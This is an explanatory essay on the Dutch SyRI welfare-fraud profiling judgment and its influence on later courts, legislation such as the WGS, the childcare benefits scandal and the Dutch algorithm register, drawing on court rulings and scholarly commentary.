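# Anton Ekker's SyRI case and its influence on algorithmic accountability law and the EU AI Act

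## The SyRI case: how the system worked and what the court decided

Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), or SyRI, was a Dutch government system that linked personal data from several public bodies to flag people and companies for possible benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. It had a legal basis from January 2014. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled, in *NJCM et al. v the State of the Netherlands*, that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the right to respect for private life. Amsterdam lawyer Anton Ekker represented the claimants. In a statement carried in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Philip Alston, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, called the ruling one of the first anywhere to stop welfare authorities, on human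 rights grounds, from using digital technology.

### The claimants and the UN rapporteur

Ekker ran the case with Douwe Linders of the firm SOLV, according to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*. Their clients included three general civil rights organisations: NJCM (the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists), Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (the Civil Rights Protection Platform) and Privacy First. A fourth organisation, Koepel van DBC-Vrije Praktijken, works to protect the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. The National Client Participation Council, a consultative body for people who depend on the benefit agencies, also sued, as did the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari.

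The coalition served the summons in March 2018. FNV, the country's largest trade union, heard of the case through a publicity campaign and a talk show and joined that July, according to *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020). Both took part in the case, Hendrickx as a lawyer at NJCM's litigation project and Wisman as chairman of the Platform. By their account, the union's arrival gave the lawyers an extra round of argument, which they used largely to address the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also gave the coalition a network of members in Rotterdam, where SyRI was being used in two poor neighbourhoods. After flyers, posters and a neighbourhood meeting, the mayor ended the city's use of SyRI in July 2019, seven months before the judgment.

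Alston learned of the case in February 2019, at a meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for litigation on digital rights. That September he sent the court an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) quotes him comparing SyRI to "fraud inspectors knocking on every door", but only in poor areas. Alston accepted that welfare fraud exists and deserves punishment, but he objected that the effort against the poor was out of all proportion to the effort against other income groups. He also relied on the right to social security, a treaty right separate from privacy. According to Leijten's *The Dutch SyRI Case*, he argued that a state may withdraw benefits only on reasonable grounds and with due process, and that recipients cannot contest a risk score if they do not know how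 the system produced it.

### From request to risk report

The authorities were linking data in this way before the SyRI law existed. In 2005 they began a project called Waterproof, which compared water consumption with the declared living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Very low consumption might mean that someone claiming the higher benefit for single people was living with a partner elsewhere. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project, and the investigation service then moved such linking into a closed environment known as the black box, which ran until 2010. This history comes from the English text of The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). When the government put SyRI into law, the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's chief legal adviser,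 objected. Hendrickx and Wisman write that no member of parliament voted against the law.

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration or the employee insurance agency, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply the system. They had to state the project's aim, the data each would supply, and the risk model, which was the set of indicators, links and cut-off score used to select people for checks. A steering group advised the minister, who announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette, but no rule required anyone to inform residents by letter.

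The data could come from 17 categories: work, fines and other sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance history, education, pensions, reintegration into work, debts, benefits and allowances, permits, and whether a person had health insurance. The Council of State found it hard to think of personal data that fell outside the list.

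A foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau (Benefits Intelligence Agency), collected the files and pseudonymised them, replacing names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and keeping the key in a separate file. Its computers then compared the coded records with the risk model. The state told The Hague District Court that each indicator carried points, with more points for less likely circumstances. Cases that reached the cut-off became "potential hits", and the rest went no further.

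In an example with invented numbers, the cut-off is 8 points. A housing allowance that does not match a person's registered address counts for 3, several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood for 4, and a bank account known to the tax administration but not the municipality for 6. A resident with the mismatched allowance and the unknown account scores 3 + 6 = 9 and becomes a potential hit. Her neighbour, with the mismatched allowance and the garages, scores 3 + 4 = 7 and does not. If the designers had given the bank account 4 points instead of 6, the first resident would also have scored 7 and would not have been a potential hit, even with the same data. The three indicators resemble examples that the government gave in public, but it kept the real indicators, weights and cut-off secret, along with the "links" that formed the third part of the model.

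For potential hits, the foundation used the key to restore the names and sent the data to the analysis unit of the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. Its staff removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent the bodies in the alliance a risk report, a notice that a named person or company was worth investigating. The police and public prosecutors could receive it on request. The report could stay in a register for two years. People could ask whether they were in the register, but nobody told them unless they asked. A risk report could not be the only ground for a fine or the loss of a benefit. The body that received it had to investigate and then tell the minister what it had found, so that the Inspectorate could adjust the model.

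The state rarely used SyRI. The Hague District Court counted five SyRI projects after the law took effect. AlgorithmWatch reported that the authorities had cancelled three, and that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had found no new case of fraud detected through any of them.

### What the two sides said SyRI was

At the hearing on 29 October 2019, the three judges first had to establish what SyRI did. *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, 2019) describes the session. It was written by Christiaan van Veen, whose project at New York University had worked on Alston's brief. The state said SyRI simply compared existing files to find inconsistencies, using fixed indicators and no machine learning. The claimants described a dragnet over whole neighbourhoods that pooled unrelated data and built profiles of their residents.

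The judges asked why the model had to be secret. The state's lawyer said that people would game it, for example by leaving their taps running if they knew that water use was an indicator. The judges also asked how the authorities chose a neighbourhood. They remarked that people in Bloemendaal, one of the country's richest municipalities, like classical concerts, while many people in a problem neighbourhood receive benefits, and asked why that justified using SyRI. The lawyer conceded that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in these areas and treated a higher share of residents on benefits as sufficient reason.

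The Hague District Court wrote that it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct, because the state had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, the court accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, although the legislation allowed both. The claimants failed to persuade the court that the data collection was unstructured or random, because the list of data categories, though very long, was closed.

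### The reasoning under Article 8

Dutch courts cannot test an act of parliament against the national constitution, as Leijten points out, but they must set it aside if it conflicts with a treaty provision that binds everyone, such as Article 8 ECHR. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including the country's economic wellbeing. To be necessary, the interference must strike a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion (proportionality), and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim (subsidiarity).

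The claimants had also invoked the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. The Hague District Court considered it through Article 8 of the Convention. The Convention guarantees a minimum level of protection, and EU law may go further. Both sides had argued on the basis that this minimum includes the general principles of data protection, and the court agreed. It therefore interpreted Article 8 in the light of three principles from the GDPR and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Transparency means that people can find out what happens to their data. Purpose limitation means that a body does not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. Data minimisation means that it processes no more data than the purpose requires. The court found a violation of the Convention and did not rule on any specific article of the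 GDPR.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to count as a proper basis in law, and instead considered whether the interference was necessary.

The court first sided with the state, accepting that there was a pressing social need. It reasoned that fraud undermines support for social security and that the government ought to use new technology against it. The state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They did object that SyRI had achieved nothing and that stricter checks on applications would work better. The court replied that the case law does not require a state to prove beforehand that an instrument is effective.

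The Hague District Court took the standard for the rest of its analysis from *S. and Marper v the United Kingdom*, a 2008 European Court of Human Rights judgment on the storage of fingerprints and DNA. The European Court had held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears a "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The Hague court applied this idea even though the Dutch legislature had claimed no such role and SyRI stored no DNA. It reasoned that people can hardly gauge what a system like SyRI does to their private lives, so the law must protect them against abuse and arbitrariness.

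The legislation failed that test mainly because nobody outside the government could check the risk model. The law did not specify which facts could justifiably point to a higher risk, which type of algorithm the model used, or how the Inspectorate had validated it. People with a risk report against them could hardly defend themselves. The law required the data of people without a risk report to be destroyed within weeks, but the court still counted it as a defect that they could not find out whether the authorities had processed their data on correct grounds.

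Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out bias. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which the court did not consider disproportionate in itself. But the court saw a risk that a system using so much data and risk profiles might unintentionally make connections based on a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. Without insight into the model, no one could say whether the safeguards were enough. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. Van Veen's *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, published by OpenGlobalRights, ties this passage to Alston's brief, but the judgment mentions the rapporteur only as a supporter, alongside FNV, of the claimants' argument about discrimination and stigma. The court's reasoning does not use his argument about social security. Leijten regrets this because it makes a dispute about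 welfare look like one about privacy alone.

The last defect was that no independent party reviewed each project as a whole, before the data were linked, to decide whether the intrusion was justified. Each body in an alliance judged for itself whether its own data were necessary. The steering group could only advise, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The Inspectorate sat in the steering group, could join an alliance, and also made the final selection. The state also did not carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people concerned, for each project. It relied on one it had made for the legislation before the GDPR applied, and the court could not establish whether that assessment met the GDPR's requirements.

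### What the court ordered and what it left open

The Hague District Court declared that the provisions on SyRI, Section 65 of the SUWI Act (the statute on the organisation of work and income agencies) and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree, had no binding effect. The minister therefore no longer had a legal basis for running SyRI. The court did not order an immediate halt to the system, although AlgorithmWatch and others reported that it had. The practical result was much the same.

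Formally, the declaration applies only to four organisations and the people whose interests they represent. Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands, so this restriction has little effect. The court ruled the other claimants' claims inadmissible because the National Client Participation Council has no legal personality and the two writers could not show a concrete connection between SyRI and their own lives.

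The court left Section 64 of the same act in force. This section allows public bodies to form alliances against fraud and requires members to give each other the data they need. The court found its purpose specific enough and saw no conflict with Article 8, so these exchanges could continue without SyRI. On the day of the ruling, Privacy First announced that the government could no longer simply combine data about people it had no good reason to suspect. That goes further than the judgment. The court said explicitly that using risk profiles for supervision is not in itself contrary to Article 8.

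The court refused the claimants' request for the risk models of two projects. It reasoned that a separate procedure before the administrative courts exists for such requests, and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to hand the models over. The risk models therefore remained secret, even though their secrecy was largely why the claimants won. The court also refused to order the destruction of all SyRI data because it considered that demand too general.

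Article 22 GDPR bans, with exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Profiling is broader and covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or economic situation. Both sides agreed that SyRI involved profiling. The claimants, especially FNV, argued that a risk report was also an automated decision, since the removal of false positives did not amount to meaningful human intervention. The court held that a risk report has no legal effect but does have a similarly significant one, because it can remain in the register for two years and reach the police. The court expressly did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 or whether an exception applied, since the answer made no difference to its review under Article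 8 ECHR.

The state did not appeal, so the judgment is final. State Secretary Tamara van Ark announced this on 23 April 2020 and said she wanted to explore the use of risk models in social security further, Hendrickx and Wisman report. The judgment left her room to do so. A court might accept a similar system if it were more transparent, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

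### Ekker's own account

Later in 2020, Ekker took questions from the public on the online forum Edgeryders. In that discussion, *Hi, I'm Anton Ekker and I won the first case*, he writes that the coalition had talked to the ministry before suing, but officials did not seem to understand the human rights problem. The coalition then filed freedom of information requests for the algorithm and its indicators. The state missed its legal deadlines and eventually released little of relevance. However, AlgorithmWatch credits requests by the Platform with revealing that the government used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods.

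Ekker thought that the judges struggled with the technical side of SyRI, partly because the state gave them so little detail, and that this "probably worked in our favor". The judgment supports this. The state called its model a simple decision tree with validated indicators, and the court answered each time that it could not check. If the state had shown the judges its model, in confidence if necessary, the claimants would at least have had to argue about what it contained. Ekker also said that Alston's brief "certainly helped" by making the social importance of the case clear. That is a participant's impression, and the judgment alone can neither confirm nor refute it.

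Ekker had wanted a broader ruling on proportionality than the court gave. He told a questioner that the claimants had argued a system like SyRI can never be proportionate because it is "untargeted", meaning that it searches the data of everyone in an area without suspecting any of them. If the court had accepted this argument, greater transparency could not have made SyRI or a successor lawful. The court held instead that SyRI was not inherently disproportionate. It objected to the missing safeguards, and accepted that other legal safeguards might compensate for keeping the model secret.

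When asked why the government had not tried SyRI in richer neighbourhoods, Ekker agreed that it might have found much more fraud there. He joked that the claimants had not said so in court because rich people have a right to privacy too. AlgorithmWatch gives estimates of 150 million euros a year for welfare fraud and 22 billion for tax fraud.

Ekker was also sceptical about prediction itself. He pointed out that government databases are often unreliable, and that even if only 2 per cent of the outcomes are wrong, this affects a large number of people. He suggested that human involvement in decisions about fraud should perhaps be mandatory. Analysts at the Inspectorate did review SyRI's potential hits, but the court found this check insufficient because the way they made the final selection was not public either.

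## How later courts, lawmakers and scholars have used the judgment

The state did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed The Hague District Court's reasoning. Other Dutch courts may follow the judgment if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. Alston nevertheless said the ruling "sets a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (2020).

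### A ruling about one statute

Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, legal scholars at Radboud University, are more cautious than Alston. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (*European Journal of Social Security*, 2021), they conclude that the ruling's direct legal effects are limited. They point out that the court assessed one statute in its own circumstances. The court never learned what technology SyRI used or how much of the process was automatic, so its judgment offers little guidance on automated decisions in general. They think a more transparent system might survive a challenge.

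They expected more from the indirect effects. Some members of parliament said afterwards that they should not have passed the SyRI legislation without a debate. In 2020 Ekker said that members of parliament seemed more aware of the legal problems and that cases like this "might actually help". These are participants' statements about attitudes. In 2021 Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it was too early to tell whether politicians would write different laws as a result.

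Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find two errors in the judgment. First, the court wrote that the right to respect for private life includes the protection of personal data, but the two rights only overlap. Data protection law covers a telephone directory because it contains personal data, yet a listing there does not necessarily intrude on anyone's private life. A stalker who follows someone down the street intrudes on private life, but data protection law applies only if he records or otherwise processes information about the victim. Second, the court suggested that the minimum protection under the ECHR is at least as high as the protection under the GDPR and the EU Charter. It is lower, because the European Court of Human Rights applies Article 8 to personal data only if they concern private life or the processing is extensive. Both scholars regard the errors as slips with little practical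 importance. For SyRI that seems right, since both sides accepted that the system interfered with private life.

Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, consider the link between the ECHR and the GDPR a more serious weakness. The EU Charter requires its rights to offer at least as much protection as the matching Convention rights, but this does not mean that the Convention must include any extra protection EU law provides. They think the court failed to justify reading that extra protection into the Convention, and that it could have applied the GDPR directly, alongside Article 8. They suspect that Article 8 was more convenient because Dutch judges often apply the Convention, and because relying on it let the court avoid a technical analysis of the GDPR and possibly a referral to the EU Court of Justice. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen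 Borgesius add that some fraud investigations may fall partly outside the GDPR, whereas the Convention clearly covered SyRI.

The Dutch court's reading of EU principles into Article 8 affects how the ruling can be used abroad. A Swiss court, for example, must apply the Convention but not the GDPR, and could reasonably refuse to read Article 8 this way. Courts inside the EU can apply those principles directly, so they need the Dutch argument less.

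### The dispute over discrimination

Scholars disagree most about how the court handled discrimination, since it noted a risk of bias without finding that SyRI discriminated. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call it innovative that the court linked equal treatment to the right to private life. Appelman and colleagues see a danger in this link. The court did not use Article 14, the Convention's ban on discrimination. It objected that nobody could check the risk of bias because the model was secret, so the state could answer the objection by publishing its indicators and showing that they were not biased. Appelman and colleagues fear that this turns a political question about how the state treats people who depend on it into a technical one.

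In *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, Rachovitsa and Johann (2022) use SyRI to show that deliberate opacity hampers people's rights and weakens the courts that should protect them. They question whether data protection law, human rights law and rules on algorithmic accountability, even in combination, are suited to dealing with discriminatory effects.

Critics are therefore right that the privacy ruling left discrimination undecided, but it is less clear that the court could have decided it. To find that the model treated people differently because of their origin, the judges needed to know what was in it or whom it had flagged. The same secrecy would have hindered a claim under Article 14.

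Statistics might have supported a discrimination claim against SyRI. In *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children in special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the state must then rebut. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, cites the case as a model for dealing with structural discrimination by algorithms. The state admitted that it used SyRI only in "problem districts", but this revealed little about how the model ranked the people living there. To make an argument like the one in *D.H.*, the claimants would have needed figures on who was the subject of risk reports.

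Popescu Ljungholm uses SyRI mainly as an example of failed enforcement. In her view, both the Convention and the GDPR would have prohibited the system if anyone had applied them properly, but the law relied on objections from individuals who did not know that the system had assessed them. The secrecy supports her argument, but she counts six years in which GDPR enforcement produced no action, although the GDPR had applied for less than two years when the court ruled. The case also shows a partial remedy, because organisations brought it on behalf of others and nobody had to prove that SyRI had flagged them personally.

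She also writes that SyRI failed the Convention's "quality of law" test, which requires legislation to be clear and foreseeable enough, but the court expressly left that question open. Appelman and colleagues criticise the court for this. They argue that it gave some legitimacy to the secrecy by going straight to whether SyRI was necessary, because it treated secrecy as a defect that the state could repair with other safeguards.

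### Slovakia's cash register case

The Slovak Constitutional Court (2021) ruled on the legality of a system called eKasa, which required Slovak businesses to send every receipt to a central tax database in real time. The tax authority combined the receipts with other data, and an undisclosed system used them to list the businesses most likely to be breaking the rules, so that inspectors could check those first. eKasa clearly resembled SyRI, although it assessed businesses, while SyRI mostly assessed people on low incomes.

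husovec.eu's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* includes a machine translation of the main passages of the Slovak ruling. In one of them, the court lists SyRI and the British algorithm that adjusted school grades in 2020 as foreign examples of automated assessment without enough supervision. But it cites a Human Rights Watch page on SyRI from November 2019, three months before the Dutch ruling. The passage is evidence that the system had become a warning abroad, but not that the Slovak judges relied on the Dutch judgment. Both courts also cite the "special responsibility" of states that use new technology, which they took from *S. and Marper*. This shared source may explain some of the similarity between the rulings.

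The Slovak court held that automatically assessing someone on the basis of personal data interferes with their rights, even if nothing happens to them as a result. Parliament must therefore authorise such assessments explicitly. The law on cash registers did not mention them, so the tax authority had no legal basis for its risk scores. The court noted that it did not know how the scoring worked and did not need to know, because the legal basis was missing, so the Slovak state could not benefit from secrecy in the way the Dutch state might have.

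The same approach would not have resolved the SyRI case so quickly, because the Dutch parliament had passed a law specifically for SyRI. The judges in The Hague would have had to decide whether that law was precise enough, since it did not specify the indicators or the type of algorithm.

The Slovak Constitutional Court was also stricter about speculative uses of data. Shops could send the tax authority a code identifying the buyer, such as a loyalty card number. The state could justify this only by its plans for future use, and the court ruled that possible later usefulness is not a legitimate purpose. It also rejected the argument that the authority made little use of the code at the time, because a court reviewing a law must consider what the law allows. The Hague court had touched on this difference between what a law allows and how it is used when it observed that the SyRI legislation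 left room for deep learning, even though the state was not using it.

The Slovak judges set out requirements for any future system, in more detail than anything in the SyRI judgment. People must be able to learn that the system exists and how it affects them, for instance through a public register, according to husovec.eu. Independent reviewers must examine the data, models and error rates before the system starts and while it is running. The court did not think the GDPR alone provided this, because its enforcement depends too much on individuals asserting their rights. The tax authority had not even carried out a data protection impact assessment. The court held that the GDPR clearly required one, and that people could request it under freedom of information law.

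The Council of Europe, which is responsible for the Convention, cites the Dutch ruling directly in its guidance *Right to privacy and data protection*, as an example of how AI in social services can fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. The guidance is not legally binding.

### When a score is itself a decision

The Hague court did not decide whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. The same question often arises when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The organisation that calculates the score can claim that it decides nothing, while the one that acts on it can point out that an employee signed the decision. Article 22 would protect hardly anyone if courts accepted both arguments.

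The EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, on 7 December 2023, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it decisively, as Popescu Ljungholm explains. The case concerned a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. If a bank refuses almost everyone who scores below a certain level, the agency's score settles the matter, and Article 22 applies to the agency. But if the bank's staff also study the applicant's income and often lend despite a low score, the score may be only one factor among several.

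Whether SyRI's output would have counted as decisive depends on the decision in question. No one could lose a benefit because of a risk report alone, so the report was probably not decisive there. The score could well have been decisive in choosing whom to investigate, unless the Inspectorate's analysts exercised real judgment when they removed false positives.

An Austrian court has since considered what real judgment involves, in a case about AMAS, a system the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court distinguished the case from *SCHUFA* because the service's advisers had genuine authority to decide. They could see detailed explanations of a classification and ask for a plausibility check if they doubted it. They also had to discuss the result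 with the jobseeker and record any disagreement. The Dutch state had not disclosed how its analysts made the final selection, so it would have struggled to show anything comparable.

Even a finding that SyRI made automated decisions would not necessarily have ended it. Article 22 allows such decisions if national law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. Appelman and colleagues point out that the GDPR's preamble specifically mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a permissible use. The court would then have had to decide whether the safeguards in the SyRI legislation were good enough, which is more or less what it decided under Article 8.

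In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice later ruled that a company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision simply by invoking trade secrets. The company must describe in an understandable way the procedure and principles that it actually applied. The Dutch state instead defended secrecy because it feared that people would game the model, so the ruling does not settle whether a government may withhold its fraud indicators. Both EU cases grew out of commercial credit scoring. They share a legal problem with SyRI, but that alone is no evidence that the Dutch judgment influenced them.

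### Ekker's cases for Uber and Ola drivers

Ekker returned to court over automated decisions, this time representing drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In 2020 he compared Uber's software with SyRI and considered it far more invasive, both in the volume of data it used and in its possible effects on drivers. In separate requests, he sought the drivers' data, partly so that they could organise and bargain collectively, and challenged Uber's practice of automatically dismissing drivers for suspected fraud. The arguments about secrecy and automated decisions carried over from SyRI, but now rested directly on the GDPR. In 2021 a Dutch court recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision, for the first time in Europe according to Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius. The drivers won more on appeal in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber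 had dismissed several of them by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. Ekker and his comparison link these cases to SyRI, but the drivers could have made the same claims under the GDPR if SyRI had never existed.

### The law that critics call "Super SyRI"

Soon after the judgment, the Dutch government sent parliament a bill, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), that gives partnerships of public and other bodies a legal basis for pooling personal data and analysing it automatically. The fields it names are financial fraud, money laundering, organised crime, and complex cases involving both care and public safety. Benefit fraud is not among them, but the version before the Senate in 2021 allowed the government to add partnerships in other fields by decree, and Appelman and colleagues note that these could include social welfare.

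The government argued that existing partnerships lacked a proper legal basis for sharing data, and that agencies needed to work together because many social problems fell under more than one agency. In January 2021 the coalition behind the SyRI case warned the Senate that the bill was a blueprint for more scandals like the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. That November the Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject the bill, warning of Kafkaesque situations for large numbers of people.

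Appelman and colleagues object mainly that the WGS is a framework law, which leaves many details to later decrees. They base this objection on the SyRI judgment, arguing that if a state has a special responsibility to balance the benefits of new technology against privacy, parliament should debate each use in its own context, and that a framework law prevents this. In 2019, the Council of State had already recommended separate laws for each sector. The objection is a reasonable extension of the judgment, but the court never said that a framework law would violate Article 8.

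The WGS contains safeguards that SyRI lacked, including regular privacy audits and committees that advise the partnerships on whether their data processing is lawful. An advisory committee may not be enough, since The Hague court faulted SyRI's steering group partly because it could only advise.

The plan for the WGS predates the SyRI judgment. A government working group had explored a framework law in 2014, and the Council of State gave its advice on the bill the year before the ruling. The judgment may have influenced the two later rounds of amendments, but so may criticism from the Council of State, campaigners and members of parliament. Appelman and colleagues write that the bill clearly shows the impact of the judgment, which is a stronger claim than the dates support. The Senate passed the bill in June 2024, and the WGS took effect in March 2025. Dutch courts can review it under Article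 8, as the court in The Hague did with the SyRI legislation.

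## The childcare benefits scandal and the Dutch algorithm register

The SyRI coalition cited the childcare benefits scandal in its warning about the WGS. The scandal involved a different ministry and risk model from SyRI, and it did far more harm. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay their benefit in full, often tens of thousands of euros. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, puts the number of parents involved at more than 35,000.

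### How parents came to owe so much

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96 per cent of the hourly price of childcare, depending on the parents' income. The state pays it in advance and settles the amount at the end of the year, so a parent whose income has risen may have to pay some of it back. But if the tax authority found an irregularity, which could be as minor as a missing signature, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

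In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs 15,000 euros a year and the benefit covers 80 per cent, or 12,000 euros. The parents must pay the other 3,000 euros, but have proof of paying only 2,500. A proportionate correction would count 14,500 euros as the real cost and reduce the benefit to 11,600 euros, leaving 400 euros to repay. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have to repay all 12,000 euros.

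The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it reversed its position and held that the tax authority could consider proportionality in each case. Parents whom officials had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence also lost the right to a standard payment plan, under which the authority would have written off any debt remaining after two years.

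Officials chose many of the parents without any risk model. In 2013, after news that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants to claim allowances improperly, parliament demanded stricter checks, and the tax authority set up a team to investigate childcare providers. In its best-known case, the team acted on suspicions from local government about a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Visits to sixteen childminders turned up no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 the authority classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality. In many such cases, the team assumed without supporting figures that 80 per cent of the people involved were guilty.

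The tax authority also used a machine-learning risk classification model to score benefit applications and select those an official should check. Blokker, drawing on earlier research, lists a foreign background and the distance between home and childcare among its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this use unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also used nationality separately when looking for organised fraud.

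A parliamentary committee of inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), in December 2020. It concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a general election.

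### How SyRI and the scandal became one story

SyRI came under the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, while the tax authority is part of the Ministry of Finance. The coalition served its summons against SyRI in March 2018, six months before the press brought the childcare benefits scandal to wide attention, and the court ended SyRI ten months before the inquiry into the scandal reported. SyRI and the scandal are easy to confuse because childcare benefit is formally a Social Affairs programme and the tax authority could supply data to SyRI projects.

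Blokker nevertheless writes that the use of SyRI in childcare benefits led to the scandal, and that the coalition formed in response to it. His own account of the childcare model does not fit SyRI, because he describes a machine-learning system that selected parents for audits, and The Hague District Court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining. The SyRI judgment did not concern the childcare model, but Blokker's mistake makes it look as if the court stopped the cause of the scandal.

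The coalition linked the two cases for a different purpose when it warned the Senate about the WGS. Its warning concerned future data sharing and did not depend on SyRI having harmed the parents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the childcare model in terms close to those of the SyRI judgment. It reported that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores, and it called the use of nationality racial profiling. The similarity is that both systems selected people secretly and outsiders could not check them for bias.

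The comparison misleads when it suggests that an algorithm alone ruined the parents. The model could put a family under scrutiny, but the recovery rules turned a small error into a debt of thousands of euros, and officials applied those rules and rejected objections. Families the team found through a tip faced the same demand. Removing the model would have spared some parents a discriminatory check but left the all-or-nothing recovery rules in place. If only those rules had changed, the debts would have been smaller, but people without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks.

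In a debate in April 2024, Six Dijkstra, an NSC party member of the lower house of parliament, said that fraud-detection algorithms used by the tax authority, the employee insurance agency UWV, the city of Rotterdam and the student finance agency DUO had been unlawful or openly discriminatory (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2024). He did not include SyRI in this list. He said that someone had often spotted the problem in time, but those in charge had ignored every warning. He doubted that more frameworks and impact assessments would fix bad administration.

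### Where the Dutch measures came from

The government launched its algorithm register, a public website on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, in December 2022. A 2025 government letter to the Tweede Kamer links the register to the scandal by citing a motion from the 2020–2021 session, number 16 in parliament's file on the childcare inquiry (35 510). Another motion in the same file asked for a review of government algorithms. In October 2024, Ergin, a member of parliament for DENK, also attributed the register to the scandal when asking why it contained so few AI systems. Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered the question about numbers but neither confirmed nor disputed the register's origin. *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), which records their exchange, does not mention SyRI.

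The main defect the court found in SyRI was its secrecy, and a register is an obvious remedy for that. It is plausible that the judgment influenced the national register, but the only evidence is the register's content and timing. The national register also had a municipal model to follow, because Amsterdam had opened its own register in September 2020, seven months after the judgment and before the inquiry reported.

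Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the IAMA, the Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms, for the interior ministry in 2021. Public bodies use it to answer questions about why they want an algorithm, what data it will use, how it works, what staff will do with the output, and which human rights are at stake. These questions cover much of what the SyRI court could not find out. In his answers to Ergin, Szabó recommended the IAMA as a way to weigh risks before the EU AI Act required it, without mentioning SyRI or the scandal. But he said that a separate protocol for stopping a discriminatory algorithm and repairing the damage incorporates lessons from the childcare benefits and DUO cases.

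The data protection authority has been the coordinating supervisor of algorithms since 2023. The coalition agreement of December 2021 had promised a supervisor to guard against opaque, discriminatory and arbitrary algorithms, but the passage did not mention SyRI or the scandal. A special department of the authority identifies risks, shares knowledge with other supervisors and must publish a national risk analysis twice a year. It does not approve each system before use, so the independent prior review that the court found missing from SyRI is still not part of its role. The authority can also enforce the GDPR, but usually after a violation. It fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, nearly two years after the first official committee recommended wider compensation for parents.

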